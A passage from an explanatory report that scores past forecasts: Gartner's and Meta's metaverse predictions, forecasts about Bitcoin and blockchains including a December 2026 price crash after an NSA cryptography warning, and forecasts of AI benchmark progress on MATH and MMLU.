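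If a metaverse needs all of these features, none existed in 2026 and the correct figure is zero. Roblox and Fortnite are separate places with separate accounts and money. If being shared and working on any device is enough, Roblox qualifies. In a 2008 talk to librarians, one speaker used an even broader definition, dividing the metaverse into four parts, one of which included Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. By that definition, the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day are already in the metaverse.

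| What counts as the metaverse | People, if all of them stay an hour a day | Share of the 2.1 billion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Worlds | about 200,000 | 0.01% |
| Roblox | 138 million | 7% |
| Roblox and an equally large Fortnite | 276 million | 13% |
| Meta's social apps | 3.64 billion | 175% |

The table applies different definitions to the same behavior, and the result ranges from almost nothing to a comfortable success. This protects a forecaster, because a prediction can attract attention when readers imagine millions of people working and shopping inside a digital world, and a defender can later use a looser definition that counts a lot of children playing games on their phones.

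The weakest version is safe because it predicts hardly any change. Billions of people were already using social media in February 2022, so a definition that includes it may have made the forecast true on the day Gartner published it. Checking this would require knowing how many people met the definition at the time, but the 2022 release doesn't give that number.

A respondent to the 2008 survey noticed the same problem with its scenario for 2020, which the respondent called "accidentally right". The respondent explained that most people in rich countries would be using digital models of the real world, if only to look at the traffic in their city. Checking a map on a phone would then count towards the success of a prediction about the metaverse.

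A sceptic can also exploit a loose definition by judging a nearly correct forecast by its strictest reading. Gartner's forecast was too high by a factor of seven or more on any reading in which a metaverse is a virtual place that people share, so Gartner cannot blame a strict reading for the miss.

On the same day, Gartner also predicted that 30% of the world's organizations would have products and services "ready for metaverse" by 2026. This prediction is too vague to score because there is no test for readiness, and even a shop whose website works on a tablet might count.

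Forecasts of the metaverse's market size depend on how broadly "metaverse" is defined, as well as on estimates of spending. In 2022 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that it could be worth up to $5 trillion by 2030, while the bank Citi estimated $8 trillion to $13 trillion. The difference between Citi's low and high figures is as large as McKinsey's whole estimate. Citi assumed that people could enter the metaverse on phones and computers, which allowed for as many as five billion users.

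TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) describes a later forecast based on a narrower assumption. In a report Meta commissioned in 2023, the forecast was that people working and playing in a shared space through headsets could add $760 billion to the US economy by 2035. None of these forecasts is due yet. They also measure different things, since a contribution to national output is not the same as an industry's sales, so a reader can't average them or treat them together as evidence that the number is large.

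### Meta's bet

Unlike Gartner, which risked only its reputation on the metaverse, Meta spent tens of billions of dollars. Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets, smart glasses and virtual worlds, lost about $88 billion between late 2020 and June 2026, by TechSpot's count. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives an operating loss of $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million for the following quarter, which brings the total loss to about $92 billion. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026, which would bring the total to just under $100 billion by the end of the year. These losses overstate the cost of the metaverse because they include spending on smart glasses.

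Meta began to scale back its metaverse work in late 2025. *Meta's Zuckerberg plans deep cuts for metaverse efforts* (Wagner, 2025) reported that executives were considering cuts of up to 30% to the metaverse group, partly because rival companies had not competed over the technology as hard as Meta had expected. In January 2026, Meta began laying off more than 1,000 people at Reality Labs and closing several studios that made virtual-reality games.

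On 17 March Meta told users that Horizon Worlds would stop working on its Quest headsets from 15 June and continue only on phones and the web. Barely a day later, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, partly reversed the decision after fans said they were heartbroken (Ahmad, 2026, *Meta U-turns on Horizon Worlds VR shutdown after user backlash*). According to UploadVR's *Meta Backtracks, Will Keep Horizon Worlds VR Support "For Existing Games"*, Bosworth said people could keep playing the games they already had in virtual reality, but Meta would not bring new games to the headsets and was putting most of its energy into the phone version.

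Zuckerberg hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. Almost five years of that decade remain, so these events don't show whether it will. Horizon Worlds alone would have to double its monthly users about every five and a half months to grow from 200,000 in January 2026 to a billion in October 2031. But Zuckerberg was writing about an industry, not one product, so users of other virtual worlds could count toward the billion. If Roblox is included, they already make up a good part of it.

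A sceptic's forecast about Horizon also missed its date. In April 2025 Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, predicted that Meta would shut metaverse projects such as Horizon Worlds before the end of that year, a prediction Wagner quotes in a December article. Meta did pull back, but it made the cuts the following January, and Horizon was still running after them.

### Better headsets, few users

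Meta's claims about technology have proved much more accurate than its claims about adoption. The company entered virtual reality in 2014 by buying the headset maker Oculus for $2 billion. The first Oculus consumer headset, the 2016 Rift, cost $599, needed a powerful external computer, and showed each eye about 1.3 million pixels. The 2023 Quest 3 cost $499, had a built-in computer, and showed each eye about 4.6 million.

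Weight improved more slowly, because putting the computer inside the headset added to the load on the wearer's face. The glasses Meta announced in September 2026 move the processor, battery and storage back out of the headset and into a separate puck that clips to a pocket. Horaczek (2026) reports in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses* that the glasses weigh about 100 grams, compared with 515 for the Quest 3. Meta also promises a sharper picture, described as "5K" in the headline of Takahashi (2026), *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing*.

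Price is the exception, because the VR Glasses will cost $1,299.99 when they go on sale in spring 2027, more than two and a half times the launch price of the Quest 3. A device that most people can't afford provides little support for a forecast about billions of people. Still, a 2021 prediction that virtual-reality headsets would become much lighter and sharper within six years looks likely to be right.

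The number of people using virtual worlds has fallen short of the forecasts. In *Our Renewed Focus in 2026* (Ryan, 2026), a Meta vice president told developers that the virtual-reality industry was growing, though less than Meta had hoped. Total spending on the Quest platform in 2025 was similar to 2024. Reality Labs took in about $1.28 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That would be enough to buy about five million headsets at $250 each, but some of the money came from glasses. Ryan says Meta leads the market by a wide margin, so it is hard to see how virtual worlds could have reached two billion daily visitors.

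Virtual worlds in 2007 show even more clearly that a technology can work without keeping its users. Second Life already ran on home computers and did roughly what its makers promised. Most people who tried it found no reason to come back, and better graphics would not obviously have given them one. The worlds that grew were built around games, a category Prentice had excluded from his forecast.

### Early or wrong

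Perhaps Gartner and Meta were too early rather than wrong. The best evidence comes from teenagers. Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026) reports a claim by David Baszucki, who runs Roblox, that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use it daily. Since the average daily user worldwide spent 2.8 hours there in 2025, the share of American teenagers spending an hour a day in a virtual world may be close to the quarter that Gartner forecast for the whole population. This is only one age group in one country, and Roblox is a collection of games on flat screens. But today's teenagers will be adults in the 2030s, and they could keep the habit.

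Roblox's daily users rose 70% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, it would have had about 258 million a year later and a quarter of the world's population by 2030. Instead, it had 138 million a year later, 9% fewer than before and its first year-on-year fall. Mobilegamer.biz attributes the slowdown to two hit games from 2025 losing popularity and to new safety measures that reduced the time people spent on the platform. Daily users were up from 123 million in the previous quarter, so the fall may be temporary.

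The phone version of Horizon Worlds is a second piece of evidence. Ryan reported that its monthly users more than quadrupled in 2025 but did not say how many there were. Ahmad adds that the app had reached 45 million downloads by March 2026, with downloads up 53% on the year before. Downloads are a poor proxy for use. If Vanian's count of a couple of hundred thousand monthly users includes people on phones, then more than 200 people had downloaded the app for each one who used it in a month. Some may have wanted only the store for headset software that the same app contained. To reach a billion people in time, Horizon would need to come close to quadrupling its users every year for more than five years.

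Tom's Guide's *A moment similar to when smartphones arrived* reports that Zuckerberg has compared the arrival of smart glasses to that of smartphones. The glasses are selling well. Meta postponed the international launch of its $799 Ray-Ban Display because American demand had exceeded its stock. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, said in October 2025 that it would have the capacity to make 10 million units before its original target of the end of 2026. Capacity doesn't measure sales, but building it early suggests that the company expects demand.

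The glasses' connection to the metaverse is less clear. The Ray-Ban Display has one small screen for short messages and photo previews, and its wearer stays in the ordinary world. Counting it as a success for a forecast about shared virtual places would stretch the definition again. Zuckerberg does see a connection. On Meta's October 2026 earnings call, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*, he said he still believed that glasses able to blend the physical and digital worlds would come "through VR first". He also said that Meta would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs" and would put AI first.

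A forecast with a date is wrong if the date passes before it comes true, even if it comes true later. The weaker claim that most people will one day spend a good part of their time in shared virtual places may still be right. The Picturephone is a reason not to dismiss it, since people did take up video calls decades after AT&T expected them to. But when a claim has no date, its supporters can always say it is too early to judge. One respondent to the 2008 survey remarked that people had been making this prediction since about 1994, and another suggested moving it from 2020 to 2030. Each missed date should make the next one a little less believable, unless some change explains why people would now want what they turned down before. Lighter glasses would matter if discomfort was the main obstacle, but they wouldn't win over a banking customer who prefers a website.

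### The advice was better than the number

Gartner told its clients not to spend much in either 2007 or 2022. In 2007 Prentice recommended limiting investment until virtual worlds had matured, avoiding large projects, and treating the effort as a "long haul" experiment run by employees who were already enthusiasts. iTnews reported that he also warned companies not to expect profits inside most virtual worlds for three years. This advice was sound, since Gartner found in May 2008 that about 90% of business projects in virtual worlds failed within 18 months, often because companies had no clear objective and had misunderstood the people they hoped to reach.

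In 2022 Gartner again cautioned against investing heavily in any particular metaverse, because it was too early to know which investments would last. It suggested that product managers take time to learn and explore. A company that followed this advice lost some staff time, while Meta, which had already invested heavily, kept losing billions of dollars every quarter.

The advice is hard to reconcile with the headlines. If a firm expected a quarter of humanity to spend an hour a day in virtual worlds within four years, it should have told its clients to hurry. A striking number brings a research firm attention, which is one reason to discount it, and the cautious advice may be closer to what Gartner's analysts believed. The advice also did not depend on the forecast, since a small experiment costs little if virtual worlds stay small and gives a company useful experience if they grow.

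Some of the advice proved wrong. Prentice also warned companies in 2007 not to ignore virtual worlds because these would significantly affect them within five years, but most companies that ignored Second Life lost nothing by doing so.

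## Forecasts that crypto would collapse or take over finance

Gartner expected the metaverse economy to run on digital currencies. Bitcoin, the best known of these, had existed since January 2009, and people had been making more extreme forecasts about it than any Gartner made about virtual worlds. Sceptics expected Bitcoin to become worthless, and enthusiasts expected it or its underlying technology to take over much of the world's finance.

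A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check, so nobody has to rely on a bank to keep it. An owner of bitcoins spends them by signing a message with a secret number, called a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Computers on the network collect valid payments into blocks and compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The winner adds its block to the chain and earns new coins. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo the puzzles from that block onward, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks. Some other blockchains choose who adds the next block without a puzzle.

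People who argue about crypto, the usual short name for these currencies and everything built on them, often run four claims together:

- the ledger will keep working;
- the coins will hold their value;
- people will pay with them;
- banks, companies and governments will move their own records of money and property onto blockchains.

The claim about the ledger is a technology claim, and the claims about payments and finance are adoption claims. The claim about value is harder to classify, because a coin's price can rise when a small number of people buy a lot of it. Bitcoin's ledger depends on the coin's value, because the people who run the computers that maintain it are paid in bitcoins and would have little reason to continue if bitcoins became worthless. But a high price doesn't imply that people pay with the coins, since someone who expects a coin to be worth ten times as much in a few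 years has a good reason not to spend it.

### What 816 respondents expected in 2015

The most widely quoted forecast about blockchains and finance comes from a World Economic Forum survey. In March 2015 one of the Forum's expert councils asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when they expected each of 21 "tipping points" it had drawn up to happen. Each was meant to mark the moment when a technology reaches mainstream society, and the answers ranged from "it has already happened" to "20+ years" or "never". The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports the 816 responses.

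Two of the 21 events concerned blockchains. Of the respondents, 57.9% expected blockchains to store 10% of global gross domestic product (GDP) within ten years, and 73.1% expected a government to collect tax through a blockchain for the first time in that period.

The survey did not ask for probabilities, so 57.9% is the share of the panel who ticked "by 2025" for the GDP forecast, not the panel's probability that it would come true by then. Someone who is 60% sure that a thing will happen by 2025 would probably tick the same box as someone who is 95% sure. Suppose 58% of a panel tick "by 2025" because they are each 60% sure, while the other 42% think the chance is only 10%. The panel's average probability is then 39%. If the two groups are instead 95% and 40% sure, the survey result is still 58%, but the average probability is 72%. A Brier score requires probabilities, so nobody can calculate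 one for the panel.

The survey also produced an average expected date for each tipping point, which for the GDP item was 2027. Taken alone, the average suggests that respondents didn't expect it by 2025, although most of them did. A minority who chose distant dates pulled the average later. The average also leaves out everyone who answered "never", which for the GDP item was 20.4% of respondents, more than for any other item except an artificial intelligence (AI) joining a company's board. The World Economic Forum considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number such as 50, and decided that this would be less sound. If it means 50 years, the average wait for the GDP item becomes

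$$0.796 \times 12 + 0.204 \times 50 \approx 19.8 \text{ years}$$

which moves the expected date from 2027 to about 2035. The choice of 50 is indeed arbitrary, but leaving those people out amounts to asking only the believers when they expect to be right.

### How to store a tenth of GDP

The wording of the GDP item has a more basic problem. GDP is a flow, the value of everything an economy produces in a year, so nobody can store it. People store the stock of assets they have built up, which for the world is worth several times annual GDP. The item therefore has at least three readings, which give different answers.

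The World Economic Forum evidently meant to compare the value of assets on blockchains with one year's GDP, because it valued all bitcoins at around $20 billion, or 0.025% of a world GDP of $80 trillion. That estimate looks too high. About 14 million bitcoins existed in March 2015 and sold for less than $300 each, so they were worth roughly $4 billion, or 0.005% of GDP. To grow from 0.005% to 10% in ten years, the share would have had to more than double every year.

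World GDP in 2025 was about $117 trillion, so the target was nearly $12 trillion. All cryptocurrencies together were worth a little over $4 trillion at their peak in October 2025, and about $3 trillion, or 2.5% of GDP, at the end of the year. Daodu's *The Crypto Market Surpasses $3 Trillion* (2026) reports that the market passed that level again in September 2026, for the first time since January. But after a crash in early December, the total in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026) was only about 1.4% of world GDP. On average, respondents expected the tipping point in 2027, so that forecast isn't due yet, but the market would have to grow more than sevenfold by the end of that year to reach the target.

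Counting every cryptocurrency overstates how much of the existing financial system has moved to blockchains, because it includes coins that exist only there. A stricter count would include only conventional assets put on a blockchain. The largest group is stablecoins, whose issuers promise to redeem them for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar, and hold reserves to do so. They were worth less than $300 billion in late November 2026, or about 0.2% of world GDP.

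On the third reading, which compares one flow with another, the forecast succeeded. Raw transfers of stablecoins came to roughly $33 trillion in 2025, more than a quarter of world GDP. Most of that was trading, automated activity and firms moving money between their own accounts, none of which counts towards GDP. Still, a defender of the forecast could cite the raw total, and the survey's wording would not rule it out.

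The tax item has also come true on a loose reading. In November 2018, five years before respondents' average date, the US state of Ohio began to let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin, which a payment company converted to dollars for the state. Fewer than ten businesses used the scheme, and Ohio closed it within a year. The Swiss canton of Zug has accepted bitcoin for taxes since 2021 under a similar arrangement. But *Deep Shift* describes a tax built into the blockchain itself, such as a small charge on each transaction, and no government appears to collect tax that way.

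### The other tipping points

If the panel was too optimistic about blockchains, that may have been because it was optimistic about everything. The table scores ten of the items, including the two on blockchains, as of the end of 2025.

| Tipping point | Respondents who expected it by 2025 | Had it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | No |
| 10% of reading glasses are connected to the internet | 85.5% | No |
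| 90% of people use smartphones | 80.7% | No |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 78.8% | No, about 74% |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 78.2% | No, far below 0.1% |
| Surgeons transplant a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | No |
| A government collects tax through a blockchain | 73.1% | Yes, on a loose reading |
| People make more trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | No |
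| A city of more than 50,000 has no traffic lights | 63.7% | Yes, before the survey |
| Blockchains store 10% of world GDP | 57.9% | No, about 2.5% |

The GDP item on blockchain reached about a quarter of its target, which was not an unusually large miss for the survey. Internet access came much closer to its target, rising from 43% of the world's population in 2015 to 74%, as estimated by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. Driverless cars fell much further short, with only a few thousand robotaxis among roughly 290 million US vehicles. Respondents were also less confident about the GDP item than about any other except the one about an AI board member.

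The traffic-light item shows how little work went into some of the definitions. Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, already had more than 50,000 people and no traffic lights when the survey went out. The council was writing about smart cities and presumably did not mean a city where police officers direct traffic by hand. The AI item had arguably happened too, since a Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it was giving an algorithm a seat on its board.

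Eight of the 21 items require only a first example of something, such as one liver or one government. The other 13 require a large share or quantity, such as a tenth of all cars. First examples should be the safer predictions, because a single enthusiast with money can often produce one, while a tenth of all cars requires millions of buyers. Yet on average, 74% of respondents expected each first example by 2025, compared with 79% for each large share or quantity. Larger audits of forecasts would be needed to show whether expert panels usually do this badly. Here the respondents seem to have assumed that widespread use follows automatically once a technology exists.

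### Forecasts that Bitcoin would fail

Mark Williams, who taught finance at Boston University, made one of the few sceptical forecasts precise enough to score. In December 2013, after Bitcoin had risen to more than $1,100 and begun to fall, he predicted in Business Insider that it would trade below $10 by the first half of 2014. He thought speculation had created a bubble, and that after it burst a bitcoin would be worth only a few dollars, because there was only a small chance that the coins would become useful.

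The bubble did burst, and by January 2015 the price had fallen to around $200, more than 80% below its peak. But at the end of June 2014, when the forecast was due, a bitcoin cost about $640, or 64 times what Williams had predicted. He was right that people were overpaying, but he overestimated how far the price would fall. He would have scored well if he had predicted a fall of half or more over the following year.

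Mike Hearn, who had been one of Bitcoin's early developers, announced in a January 2016 essay, *The resolution of the Bitcoin experiment*, that Bitcoin had failed and that he had sold all his coins. He argued that a limit on the size of blocks kept the network to a few payments a second, that it was already close to full, and that a handful of people controlled most of the computing power. The developers could not agree on raising the limit, and he saw no way to settle the argument. He expected the price to fall in the long run.

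A bitcoin cost about $430 when Hearn wrote and more than 100 times as much in December 2026, and the ledger has kept running. But much of his diagnosis has held up. Bitcoin's main ledger still handles only a few payments a second, far too few for the world's shops. Hearn assumed that a payment network that couldn't carry many payments would lose its value, but investors didn't mind. They bought bitcoins to hold, often through exchanges and funds that rarely need to use the blockchain. His claim about payments was roughly right, even though his separate claim about value was wrong.

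In March 2018, when a bitcoin cost about $11,000, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff told CNBC that in ten years it was far more likely to be worth $100 than $100,000. He argued that Bitcoin had few uses apart from money laundering and tax evasion, and he expected governments to regulate those away. The forecast runs until March 2028, but the price passed $100,000 in December 2024 and has not come near $100 since the forecast. In August 2025 Rogoff said publicly that he had been too optimistic about the United States adopting sensible regulation and had underestimated demand from the world's underground economy. By his own account, he had misjudged what governments would do but still thought he had been right about who needed Bitcoin.

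Judging crypto sceptics only by bitcoin understates how well they did, because other coins fared much worse. In January 2018 the investor Warren Buffett said he would gladly buy a five-year put option on every cryptocurrency. Such a contract pays out if the price is lower after five years. A put on bitcoin at that day's price, about $14,000, would have paid nothing, because bitcoin cost about $17,000 five years later. But over the same period the price of XRP, then one of the largest coins, fell from around $2 to 35 cents, and litecoin lost more than two-thirds of its value. Thousands of smaller coins have disappeared.

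### An investor who was right once

Tim Draper, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, bought nearly 30,000 bitcoins at a US government auction in 2014. That year he predicted that the price, then about $400, would reach $10,000 within three years. It did so in November 2017, and news coverage of his next prediction usually mentioned this success.

Draper next predicted, in April 2018, that a bitcoin would cost $250,000 by 2022. The price at the time was about $8,000, and at the end of 2022 it was about $16,500. Draper then extended his deadline by six months. He expected more retail payments to push up the price, arguing that women control most retail spending, that few of them yet owned bitcoins, and that shops would save on card fees by accepting bitcoin. By the middle of 2023 the price was about $30,000. Bitcoin's all-time high, about $126,000 in October 2025, was about half of what he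 predicted.

Williams's forecast was too low by a factor of 64, a proportionally larger error than Draper's, which was too high by a factor of 15. An investor who acted on Draper's forecast in April 2018 would still have doubled their money by the end of 2022, while one who acted on Williams's would have missed most of Bitcoin's rise.

EconoTimes' *Bitcoin's Market Value Falls to $1.002 Trillion in No. 19 Global Ranking* (2026) puts the value of all bitcoins at $1.002 trillion on 4 December 2026, in the middle of the crash. That is about 250 times their value at the time of the World Economic Forum survey. Predicting such growth in March 2015 would have seemed fanatical, but it would have been far more accurate than the sceptics' prediction that Bitcoin would die. The growth still fell far short of the enthusiasts' GDP forecast, which required assets on blockchains to reach about 3,000 times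 what bitcoins were worth at the time of the survey.

### Paying with coins

Forecasts about payments can't be checked against the price. The largest experiment was in El Salvador, which made bitcoin legal tender alongside the US dollar in September 2021. The law required businesses to accept it, and the government gave $30 in bitcoin to each citizen who signed up for its payment app, Chivo. President Nayib Bukele said Salvadorans working abroad would save about $400 million a year in fees on money they sent home.

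Conditions strongly favored adoption. Chivo worked for most people and cost almost nothing to use, and the state had ordered businesses to accept bitcoin. The economists Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households in early 2022 and found that most people who had downloaded Chivo stopped using it once they had spent the bonus. Despite the law, only about a fifth of firms accepted bitcoin, and it made up about 5% of sales.

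El Salvador's central bank reported that about 1% of remittances arrived through cryptocurrency wallets in 2023. Some of that money may have been in dollars, since the Chivo wallet handled those too. In January 2025, the legislature made accepting bitcoin voluntary and stopped people from paying taxes with it, as a condition of a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund.

Salvadorans already had the dollar, which was stable from day to day, accepted in every shop, and usable without a charged phone. The government could pay people $30 to try bitcoin, but that would not create a network effect if they stopped using bitcoin once they had spent the money.

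In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a new currency that it said would serve billions of people. It had 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, and planned to launch the currency in the first half of 2020. A reserve of bank deposits and government debt in several currencies would keep Libra's value steady. Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users at the time, so Libra seemed to have enough potential users to start a payment network.

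Facebook's planned currency, Libra, never reached the public, so nobody found out whether people wanted it. Finance ministers and central bankers objected that a private currency of that size could weaken their control over money and help criminals move it. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left the project within four months of its announcement. Facebook's remaining partners scaled the plan back to coins tied to single currencies, renamed it Diem, and sold what was left to a California bank in January 2022 for about $182 million. Even a careful estimate of demand would have missed the main obstacle, which was getting regulators' approval.

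Other companies then succeeded with stablecoins similar in design to Libra. EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026) puts the value of stablecoins in September 2026 at about 11% of the crypto market. They started small, among crypto traders who wanted a way to hold dollars between trades. By the time the United States passed a law regulating their issuers in July 2025, stablecoins were too useful to ban and, unlike Libra, had never looked likely to reach two billion people in their first year.

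Growth has not been steady. EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026) reports that total stablecoin capitalization in late November was 5.55% lower than 30 days earlier, even though monthly active addresses had reached 63.9 million. Addresses are a poor proxy for users because one person or program can control thousands of them.

Ordinary payments, such as wages, purchases and bills between companies, are a small share of stablecoin transfers. The consultancy McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated that these payments came to about $390 billion in 2025, roughly 1% of raw stablecoin transfers and about 0.02% of the world's payments. That is still more adoption, especially among businesses sending money across borders, than a sceptic who saw no use for blockchains would have predicted. But this adoption has mostly been of digital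 dollars, so the people who expected coins to replace government money were wrong about which money would move onto the blockchain.

### The crash of December 2026

For 17 years, the claim about the ledger had been the safest of the four. That changed on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. It said AI companies had reported discoveries that threatened existing cryptography. Bitcoin fell the next day to a low of $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026) reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare told people to assume the discoveries affected two common cryptographic methods,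 one of which Bitcoin uses to sign transactions.

The price kept falling until early on Saturday 5 December, when it reached $40,906, about half its level a month before (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026). Later that day the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

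The crash came before the joint statement, so the statement did not cause it. Bitcoin's price rose briefly after the statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). By Sunday morning it had recovered to $46,506. The statement named no algorithm, so it did not answer the most important question for bitcoin owners, which was whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

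Tangermann's *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Bernstein who calls Bitcoin's price a "prediction market" on whether its developers will upgrade the signatures in time. If so, a halved price would mean that traders saw roughly an even chance of disaster. But the price can't be converted into a probability, because other things were also pushing it down. On Friday the investor Martin Shkreli spread a rumour, which OpenAI denied, that the company had proved that ordinary computers can do efficiently whatever quantum computers can. Many traders had also borrowed to bet on a rise, and exchanges close such bets automatically when the price falls, which forces more selling. 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese report based on the crypto news site CoinDesk, puts these forced closures at $4.48 billion in 24 hours, of which $3.66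 billion were bets on a rise.

Professional forecasters lowered their predictions as the price fell. With less than four weeks left in 2026, the bank Standard Chartered cut its bitcoin forecast for the end of that year from $100,000 to $60,000, and its 2027 forecast from $200,000 to $100,000. Even the lower 2026 forecast required a 29% rise from the price at the time.

Geoffrey Kendrick, the bank's head of digital asset research, gave a better reason for concern than the price. He estimated that about two million bitcoins, a tenth of the total, are in wallets whose public keys are already visible. Anyone who found a practical way to calculate a private key from a public one could spend those coins. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack, and Kendrick thinks the problem can be solved. But Bitcoin has no management that can order an upgrade, and its last upgrade, in 2021, took three years.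 Hearn had complained in 2016 that Bitcoin's developers could not agree on changes. For ten years that had little effect on the price, because the network could keep running without changing much. Changing how Bitcoin signs transactions would require the developers to agree on a design and millions of owners to move their coins, and they would have to finish before anyone could steal from the exposed wallets.

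## Forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do

People have forecast the abilities of AI systems with unusual care, often giving a date, a probability and a test, so many of these forecasts can be given a Brier score. Forecasters have still been badly wrong, even when they only had to predict what AI would be able to do and not who would use it. Technology can therefore be hard to predict as well as adoption, although Meta was largely right about how good its headsets would become and wrong about how many people would use virtual worlds.

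### The MATH forecasts of 2021

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that people use to compare AI systems. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems the group had compiled, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level.

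The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people using a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters gave a full probability distribution for each score they predicted, so readers can check their stated uncertainty as well as their central guess.

The best system in August 2021 scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score for June 2022 was 50.3%. The rise was more than seven times what the forecasters had expected, and the score nearly reached their 2025 forecast three years early. On the MMLU benchmark, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of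 the forecasters' distributions.

The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were more accurate. AI systems did somewhat better than forecast at recognizing actions in videos and somewhat worse at recognizing pictures altered to fool them.

The MATH forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low if Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, on 29 June. Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due, and the record until then was about 7%. When progress comes in jumps like this, a central guess is not much use. A better forecast would have given a high probability to almost no progress and a smaller but meaningful probability to a great deal of progress.

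Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, did not reach that limit in his MATH forecast. He said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if the software had let him combine several curves into one forecast, as Metaculus does. Even then, he said, 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. Samotsvety could draw any distribution, and the June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

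A commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that forecasters should have been less certain because few people had tried to get a high score on MATH by 2021, and a low score after little effort doesn't show that a task is hard. The commenter's example was LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt entered his own forecasts for the second year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record for June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that the MMLU record was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would already give 74.2%.

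The rules for MATH also barred calculators. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, a version of the language model GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3%. Whether that counts as progress in mathematics depends on whether the forecast was about solving problems unaided or getting the right answer.

### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

A larger test began while Steinhardt was scoring his first forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022 and tried to persuade each other. They included experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biology, as well as superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions.

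By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

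| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as one yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. This method makes both groups look worse than they deserve, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so each group's misses were closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

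The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

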